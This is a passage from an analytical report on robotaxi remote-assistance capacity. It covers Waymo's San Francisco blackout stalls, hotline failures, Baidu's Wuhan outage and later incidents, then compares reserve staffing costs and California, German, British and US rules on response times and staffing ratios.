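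If only one crossing in four led to a request, each request would have had to take an agent nearly five minutes to keep all 70 agents busy. So the typical request probably took much longer than on a normal day, or something else reduced the agents' capacity. Cars may have sent several requests from the same junction as the traffic around them changed, and cars stuck in the resulting congestion may have requested other kinds of help. Perhaps only some of the 70 agents held the right certificate.

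Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have lengthened the delays. He has seen companies in this industry use such systems when requests exceed the agents' capacity, and he thinks they can cause far longer delays than the shortage alone would. He also wondered whether the cars had rejected advice from agents. Waymo's account of a backlog is consistent with a poor system for assigning requests, but doesn't confirm that there was one.

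Waymo has not published the number of requests per hour, the time agents spent on each or the longest wait. Without those figures from its logs, outsiders cannot tell whether it needed more agents or better software for assigning their work. Waymo also refused to give the hearing its ratio of agents to vehicles.

The same pool of agents also serves every city. Cyprus Mail republished a Reuters analysis that put Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles that month, so up to a third of its cars entered the outage area. A car in Phoenix that needed routine help may have waited longer than usual that evening, though nobody has reported this.

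### The hotline for emergency workers

Waymo has a phone line that police, firefighters and dispatchers can call when one of its cars is in their way. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call, which made headlines, lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes.

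Even short calls were a burden on the city that evening. Its 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, over 40% more than average, and the fire department's calls for service rose by 58%. Few of these calls concerned robotaxis, but dispatchers couldn't answer other 911 calls while they were on hold with Waymo.

The ambulance arrived at its destination near Natoma and 7th Streets 40 minutes late. Twenty-seven minutes after first calling the hotline, staff were still asking when a field team would come. A faster answer would have helped only if Waymo could have moved the car remotely, told the crew how to move it, or sent someone from nearby. The city's filing gives no information about the patient.

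Before the dispatcher called Waymo about Grant Avenue at 5:43 p.m., the city had sent robotaxi companies electronic messages at 5:32 and 5:37 telling them to avoid the area. These messages are supposed to make such calls unnecessary, but a Waymo still blocked a fire engine on its way to the scene. The city didn't say in its account whether the car was already there, or had received the instruction and couldn't leave.

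According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had delayed responses to both cars and hotline callers. They did not explain how the surge delayed the hotline. Only Waymo's Event Response Team handles contact with police, so if its specialists also handled difficult requests from cars, callers and cars would have been waiting for the same people. Even if the hotline had separate staff, they might have been overloaded, because more stuck cars lead to more calls.

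The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers placed five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. This weakens the company's description of the blackout as a novel challenge. The scale was new, but Waymo had known for six months that its hotline could leave the city without help in an emergency.

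The mayor's texts worked better than the hotline. He sent five messages in three hours, listing blocked streets from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. At the hearing, Cooper accepted responsibility for the communication failures. He also said the company had since made sure a line would always be open during large-scale events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

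Field crews were also a constraint. If each of the 63 retrievals took 30 minutes, the time per visit in the French cost model, they required more than 31 hours of work. Ten people would have needed over three hours, even without the traffic jams that must have slowed the crews.

### Robotaxis blocking other robotaxis

A line of stopped cars is harder to clear than the same number spread across a city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closing off a road at Alamo Square. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around one stalled Waymo, but that several together look dangerous.

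Smith was struck by images of Waymos blocking one another, and he argues that this gridlock is difficult to resolve if the company treats every car as independent. An agent who helps the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first has moved. A dispatcher with a map of the whole junction would help the front car first, whereas agents who take requests in order of arrival might reach it last.

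Waymo told the hearing about a new triage system for operational problems, but it is unclear from the published summary whether the system changes the order in which agents serve cars. Changing that order would be a relatively easy improvement.

Smith also questions whether these cars should be classified as Level 4, since Level 4 systems are supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He thinks Level 3, where a person must take over when the system can't continue, would arguably be more accurate for a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. His argument has force for the cars that waited in junctions, because Waymo designed them to wait for an agent's reply. But a Level 3 car needs someone ready to drive it, and Waymo's agents were only giving permission to proceed.

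### How Waymo changed the software

Waymo said in its statement that it had adopted the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adjusting it to its current scale. Its lawyer told the commission that the approach had worked in earlier, smaller outages. With fewer cars and fewer dark signals, the agents could presumably answer every request before a queue formed, so those outages gave little indication of what would happen in a large one.

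Waymo has made two main changes. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there receive this as context. When a signal looks dark, the light may have failed or the car's cameras may have missed it. Information that the whole district is without power makes a failed light the likely explanation, so the car can proceed as at a four-way stop without confirmation. Jain described the aim as cars that "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

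An alert now also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In December, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged. An alert at 5 p.m. could have eliminated most of that delay if someone had been authorized to act on it immediately. Waymo already had signs of trouble, as it had been calling cars back since 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own buildings.

Removing requests is a better remedy for this problem than adding agents. Twice as many agents would run short again once the fleet doubled, while a car that doesn't request confirmation needs no agent at any fleet size. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended Waymo's performance, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to operate without the human check.

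However, the change removes a human check on the cars' decisions. Waymo introduced the check because it was unsure about the cars' judgment at dark junctions, and it hasn't published how often agents told a car to wait when the software would have gone. If that almost never happened, the check mostly added delay, but if it happened even once in a thousand crossings, several of the 7,000 might have been dangerous without it.

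The change also covers only blackouts, which staff can mark because they now expect them. Smoke, flooding or a crowd in the street would raise different questions. And an instruction sent over the mobile network can't reach a car that has lost its connection.

In the Reuters analysis, Missy Cummings said remote staff exist for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should, and called on the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman called the blackout a warning and argued that, after the poor response to it, regulators would be derelict if they didn't require proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

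Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the commission that no company could plausibly keep enough remote staff for emergencies, because emergencies are unexpected. This is a strong objection to a plan that relies on headcount alone. Cummings's backup operators would have helped on 20 December if the agents were as overloaded as Waymo says. But in Koopman's earthquake scenario they might be unable to help, because the earthquake could knock out the network as well as the traffic signals.

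### When agents can't reach the cars

The network may not have held up completely even in December. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's scale and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its statement the next day and its January filing, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. The two explanations may both be true, with most cars waiting for an agent and some for a usable signal. Lost connections were probably the smaller problem, since most stops ended with the car driving on.

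Cruise's earlier stalls in San Francisco were different. In June 2022, dozens of its cars stopped on the city's streets after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, the day after California regulators voted to let Cruise expand its paid service, about ten of its cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. The company blamed a festival for overloading the mobile network. Fortune noted after the blackout that city officials had complained about robotaxis' abrupt, unexplained stops well before that vote.

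Extra agents could not have helped those cars, which needed a second network, software that would get them out of the lane without help, or someone to come and move them.

The largest stall reported so far in China happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze, some in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and traffic officers and Apollo Go staff went to the cars (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

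A passenger named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road while large trucks passed on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* mentions his video, in which his calls through the car's help screen repeatedly disconnected. He eventually reached customer service through an ordinary phone number. In Wuhan, as in San Francisco, the line people used to get help stopped working properly at the same time as the cars.

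Police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries, but Wang (2026) noted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the robotaxis. "System failure" could mean a lost connection, a fault in a central server or a faulty software update. In any of these cases, an available remote agent would probably have been unable to restart the robotaxis.

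Clearing 100 cars within two hours would take 25 field workers if each car took 30 minutes. A company whose remote agents each support many vehicles has no particular reason to have that many field workers on duty at 9 p.m., and cars stopped on elevated roads are harder to reach. Chinese authorities responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and ordering stricter local safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled.

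| Event | What stopped the cars | What more agents could have done |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Waiting for confirmation at dark signals; congestion; perhaps weak connections | Shortened the queue |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Lost contact with a company server | Nothing until contact returned |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Overloaded mobile network, according to Cruise | Very little |
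| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspected system failure | Probably nothing, except answer passengers' calls |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | Traffic jam, then empty batteries | Little |
| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | Water on the road | Perhaps suggested other routes |

An outsider can often tell the two main situations apart by how the cars recover. When too many requests reach too few agents, cars start moving again one by one as the agents work through the queue. This is consistent with the San Francisco stops, 96% of which ended without anyone going to the car. When the connection or a central system fails, cars stay where they are until it returns or someone arrives, regardless of the staffing ratio.

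### Fireworks and floods since the blackout

San Francisco has had at least two more mass events since Waymo changed its software, but neither tested how the cars handle dark traffic signals. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio and Crissy Field, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reports that cars without charge blocked traffic.

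A remote assistant's advice cannot help a car with an empty battery. The company's fleet managers could have kept cars away from the fireworks or sent those with a low charge home earlier. Batteries could also become a problem in a long blackout, since power cuts had already affected Waymo's buildings by 3 p.m. on 20 December.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another idled in the road while telling its rider to stay inside. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another car blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets. Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. and planned to resume when the roads and the forecast improved.

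The early reports mention only a handful of stuck cars and no trouble with the hotline. That might mean Waymo had become quicker to pause service, or only that floods affect fewer junctions than a blackout that covers a third of the city. Waymo had already dealt with floods elsewhere. In May it had paused service in five southern cities because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. It had also recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but another did the same in Atlanta after the software update.

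That sequence is a reason for caution about the blackout fix, which has not yet been publicly tested in a comparable outage. The fleet has also grown by over 60% since the blackout, to more than 4,000 vehicles, according to GSMinfo's summary of the Fast Company investigation. The extra vehicles should add few requests at dark signals if the new instruction reaches the cars, but otherwise they will add to a queue that was already too long in December.

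## Reserve capacity and the rules that require it

Waymo's new blackout instruction removes one kind of request, but the next mass event may have a different cause. To prepare for one, a company can plan to call in more agents, move work between centres, take cars out of service, order a whole fleet to park, or send people to the cars. These methods differ greatly in cost, and none works for every event.

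### More agents, or the same agents elsewhere

According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives described several improvements at San Francisco's March 2026 hearing but declined to say when the company would increase its operational capacity. McNamara had promised additional agents when needed but had not said how many there would be or how long they would take to log in.

The number of reserve agents and the time they take to log in both matter. In the earlier example of 800 cars in a blackout, a queue persisted with 70 agents but not with 134, so the company would need 64 more. On 20 December, Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after requests surged, so reserve agents who took an hour to log in would have started after the suspension.

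A company can't recruit these people on the day it needs them. Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months, and Motional's training takes about 60 days. The reserve therefore must consist of off-shift agents, supervisors, or employees in other jobs who keep their certificates current. Interiano wrote that Aurora had cross-trained some of its existing staff as agents, which would create such a reserve if some of them kept their old jobs.

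Extra agents help only when cars are still connected and just need an answer, as most of them did in San Francisco.

Moving work between centres protects a company against a different failure, the loss of a centre. Waymo has four sites and Zoox has several, while Motional's agents all work in Las Vegas and May Mobility's in Ann Arbor. In the earlier example of 3,000 vehicles with 35 agents, losing a quarter of the agents would leave 26 to handle enough work to keep 25 busy. Almost four-fifths of requests would have to wait, for about 30 seconds on average, which is tolerable. Losing a third would leave 23 agents, and the queue would keep growing.

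Transferring work between centres adds no agents, so it does little to relieve a surge caused by events on the street if the centres already share one queue. It's also less effective for specialist work. If Waymo's Michigan centre closed, the Event Response Team's members in Arizona would have to handle every crash.

### Taking cars out of service

When its agents are busy, Zoox withdraws robotaxis, which reduces the work instead of adding staff. In the 800-car example, each agent can support six cars without a standing queue, so 70 agents can support 420, and the company would have to withdraw the other 380.

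Withdrawing cars from service could cost little. Waymo's cars averaged about 0.8 trips an hour in February. At an assumed $20 a trip, withdrawing 380 of them for five hours would cost about $30,000 in fares, or perhaps double that on a busy evening.

Withdrawing cars from service works best when trouble builds slowly, as in a storm or before a large concert. In a sudden event it may come too late, as it did in San Francisco, because the cars still have to drive somewhere.

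An order for the whole fleet to park has the same weakness. If each of the 800 cars needed two more one-minute confirmations on its way to a parking place, 70 agents would take at least 23 minutes to provide them. The order makes most sense for floods, fires and earthquakes, when the cars should not be on the roads. It fails if the cars have lost contact or the streets are jammed, and in an evacuation it would take transport away from people who need it. Cars can be programmed to pull over by themselves when they lose contact, but that may not help if the fault is in the driving system.

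### People on the ground

Only field crews can clear cars that cannot move themselves, such as those that ran out of charge after San Francisco's fireworks. Keeping 25 people ready at all hours, enough to clear 100 cars in two hours, would cost the company about $7.9 million a year in each city, at the $36 hourly rate used earlier for field staff.

Contracts with towing firms would cost less, but tow trucks are most likely to be busy or stuck in traffic during the storms and blackouts that stop robotaxis.

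### The price of 64 standby agents

Keeping the 64 extra agents on duty at all hours would cost about $16.8 million a year at an assumed $30 an hour (64 × $30 × 8,760 hours). That is 8 cents a mile over the 208 million miles Waymo would drive in a year at its February rate, and it would nearly double the estimated cost of remote assistance.

An on-call reserve would be cheaper. Keeping 64 people on call at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million a year, plus wages when the company called them in. But Waymo's agents work in centres with controlled access, so people on call might have to travel there before they could help.

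A company may decline even the cheaper version because it pays the wages, while other people bear most of the delay. When its cars block a street, it loses some fares and goodwill, but the drivers behind them lose time, and a patient may wait longer for an ambulance. Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that California did not require companies to send help to a stalled car, so local emergency staff could end up doing it.

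Ordinary traffic delay probably wouldn't justify 64 permanent standby agents either. Suppose each of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco had delayed 20 people by 20 minutes. The total delay would be about 10,600 hours, worth around $210,000 at $20 an hour. The case for a reserve depends on delays to ambulances and fire engines and on events worse than a blackout, and the costs of both are much harder to estimate.

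### California's thresholds

California has the most detailed rules of any place discussed here. They come from a 2024 law (AB 1777), regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, and Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The thresholds in the table come mainly from Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

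| Duty | Threshold | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency phone line | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency message | 2 minutes | 1 July 2026 |
| Acknowledge that message | 2 minutes | 1 July 2028 |
| Send a technician to a crash, an obstruction or an immobilised car | "Immediately" after notice | 1 July 2028 |
| Avoid blocking emergency work | Penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle after 30 minutes | 1 July 2028 |
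| Tell local authorities where cars are in a fleetwide failure | "Immediately" | 1 July 2028 |

Each car must also have a voice link through which emergency workers can reach remote staff. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the same 30-second limit for that link and says the staff must know the vehicle's situation.

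The phone rule requires little reserve capacity. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers had on average about half a call open at a time, so three or four people reserved for the line could probably have answered nearly every call within 30 seconds. That would have met the rule even if hundreds of cars were still waiting for an agent.

The two-minute rule applies to when the company sends its instruction, not when the cars leave. A company could comply by sending the instruction after 90 seconds, even if a car in the area remained stuck behind a fire engine.

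The DMV's regulations also require companies to tell the department who their remote assistants are. The assistants need training, a driving licence and the ability to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. The DMV confirmed to the committee that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines. SB 1246 will require remote drivers to be in the United States, but Waymo's agents in the Philippines only give advice.

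Companies must now report immobilisations, including how long each lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from one company stopped at once. These reports will fill some gaps in the public record, but a stop counts only if the car is in an active lane and then needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Almost none of the stops in San Francisco's blackout would count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The reports would therefore miss most of the waits that extra agents could shorten.

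The regulations also let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. If a company's reserve had not kept up with its growth, the DMV could address that directly by limiting its fleet size. Kelety (2026) reported on 17 November 2026, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, that the DMV had barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

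SB 1246 should improve field response more than it improves remote staffing. In July, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) described a version that required companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. Legal 500's summary of the signed law instead refers to communications capacity for the maximum number of concurrent sessions. If that means network capacity, a company with 70 agents might comply by having a network that can carry 70 sessions, no matter how many cars were waiting for help.

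The 30-minute penalty is also a weak incentive to keep a standing reserve. A company would have to pay the full $10,000 about 1,680 times a year to match the cost of 64 standby agents. Under amendments that the Assembly's transportation committee recommended in June, the 30 minutes would start when an emergency official asked for a technician, so any time the official had already spent waiting would not count. Publicity may have more effect than the fines, because the new law requires the DMV to publish quarterly statistics for each company. The law also requires companies to record technicians' response times.

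The California Public Utilities Commission said after the blackout that it was looking into the event. Its proceedings produced Waymo's count of stoppages but do not appear to have led to a staffing requirement. In July, the communications committee listed what the commission's quarterly reports contain, including trip locations, wheelchair access, mileage and charging. The list did not include the number of agents on duty or waiting times.

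### Germany, Britain and the federal government

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. The supervisor must assess any manoeuvre a car proposes, and must contact the passengers without undue delay when a car enters a minimal risk condition. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs these duties.

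The Act doesn't set a number of vehicles per supervisor or a response time limit in seconds. In German law, "without undue delay" normally means without culpable delay. If many vehicles needed help at once, a court might therefore have to decide whether the company was at fault for having too few supervisors, or whether each supervisor had responded as soon as possible.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators for journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for driving. The operator will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, and regulations will set the details. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no staffing ratio, but a licence could include a test of surge capacity.

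The United States has no general federal rule on how many agents a company needs. Zoox is a partial exception, because its federal exemption for vehicles without ordinary controls expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA threatened enforcement over interference with emergency workers but set no response time.

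Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill, H.R. 10033, on 3 August. It would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a final NHTSA rule within two years on how automated vehicles must support emergency workers. Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in this Congress. In a strategy published on 3 September, the federal government promises a first step towards performance standards for automated driving systems but adds no binding duties.

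Senator Markey's office (2026) says his planned legislation would cover agents' location and qualifications, transmission delay, and reporting. The outline omits staffing levels and the wait for a free agent, which can be far longer than the transmission delay.

### A fixed ratio or a performance test

SB 1246 originally included a ratio of remote workers to vehicles. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that state senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, asked "where is the nearest human?" when a car has no driver, and wanted remote operators to be "at the right ratio". The first proposal was one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, the same as China's earlier limit. California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* records an amendment to one for every five.

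The ratio of one agent to five cars would have required Waymo to have 600 agents on duty instead of 70 if it had applied to all 3,000 of its cars. At $30 an hour, the additional 530 agents would have cost $139 million a year, or 67 cents a mile. The actual cost would have been lower because the bill applied only in California, but a company would still have had a strong reason to oppose it.

The main objection is that a ratio ignores how often cars need help. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the bill for disregarding requests per hour, trip or mile. A company that halved its requests through better software would still need the same number of agents to comply.

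The Assembly Committee on Transportation largely agreed. Its *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) argues that setting a fixed ratio for today's vehicles would be unreasonable because the technology will improve, and recommends waiting to see how companies comply with the 30-second phone rule. Legislators removed the ratio in June.

The committee cited Bogg and Birrell's trials, which did not closely match the work of Waymo's agents. The volunteers in the trials watched every car continuously, and Waymo's agents do not. The phone rule is also a poor substitute, because it tests the hotline rather than the queue of cars waiting for help.

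Supporters of staffing rules can reply that good average performance doesn't show what happens in a crisis. A fleet that needs little help on ordinary days can run with few agents and look efficient until a single problem affects hundreds of its cars. Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman told Reuters, in the article Cyprus Mail republished, that companies should face extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. They wanted companies to show they could handle large-scale failures.

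Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, makes a similar argument about federal standards. He wants manufacturers to identify situations where normal driving rules break down and demonstrate what their cars do in each. He also wants regulators to know what remote staff can authorise. Manufacturers' demonstrations could include a test of remote capacity.

For example, a rule could require that if 800 cars sent one-minute requests at the same moment, every car would reach an agent within five minutes. That would take 134 agents. If better software allowed three-quarters of the cars to proceed without asking for help, 34 would be enough. A fixed ratio of one agent to five cars would require 160 agents in both cases. The performance rule would let a company with better software employ fewer agents while still requiring it to handle a surge.

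An inspector can check a ratio by counting people and cars, while a surge test needs a realistic simulation and access to the company's logs. A ratio also provides some protection against events the regulator didn't foresee, but how much depends on the event. If each request in the 800-car blackout took two minutes instead of one, cars would wait three minutes for help with each request, even with 160 agents.

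One version of SB 1246 required technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. A company with 1,000 callouts a year could arrive late at all 63 retrievals on the night of a blackout and still pass if it was nearly always on time otherwise. The rule would need a separate standard for mass events.

The committee objected that even fixed arrival times for technicians were unrealistic because traffic is unpredictable. That is a fair objection to an absolute deadline for someone driving across Los Angeles, but it is less persuasive for remote agents, who don't have to travel. A regulator could therefore set a strict limit on the remote queue and a looser one for field crews.

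A company could prepare for the drills rather than for real emergencies. If every drill simulated dark traffic lights, Waymo might pass because of its new instruction without showing how it would handle smoke or a failed network. Regulators could choose the scenario without notice and include cars that stop responding, so that field crews have to take part. San Francisco's supervisors have already asked Waymo to help develop plans for major emergencies under a federal grant, and that work would be a good opportunity to try such drills.
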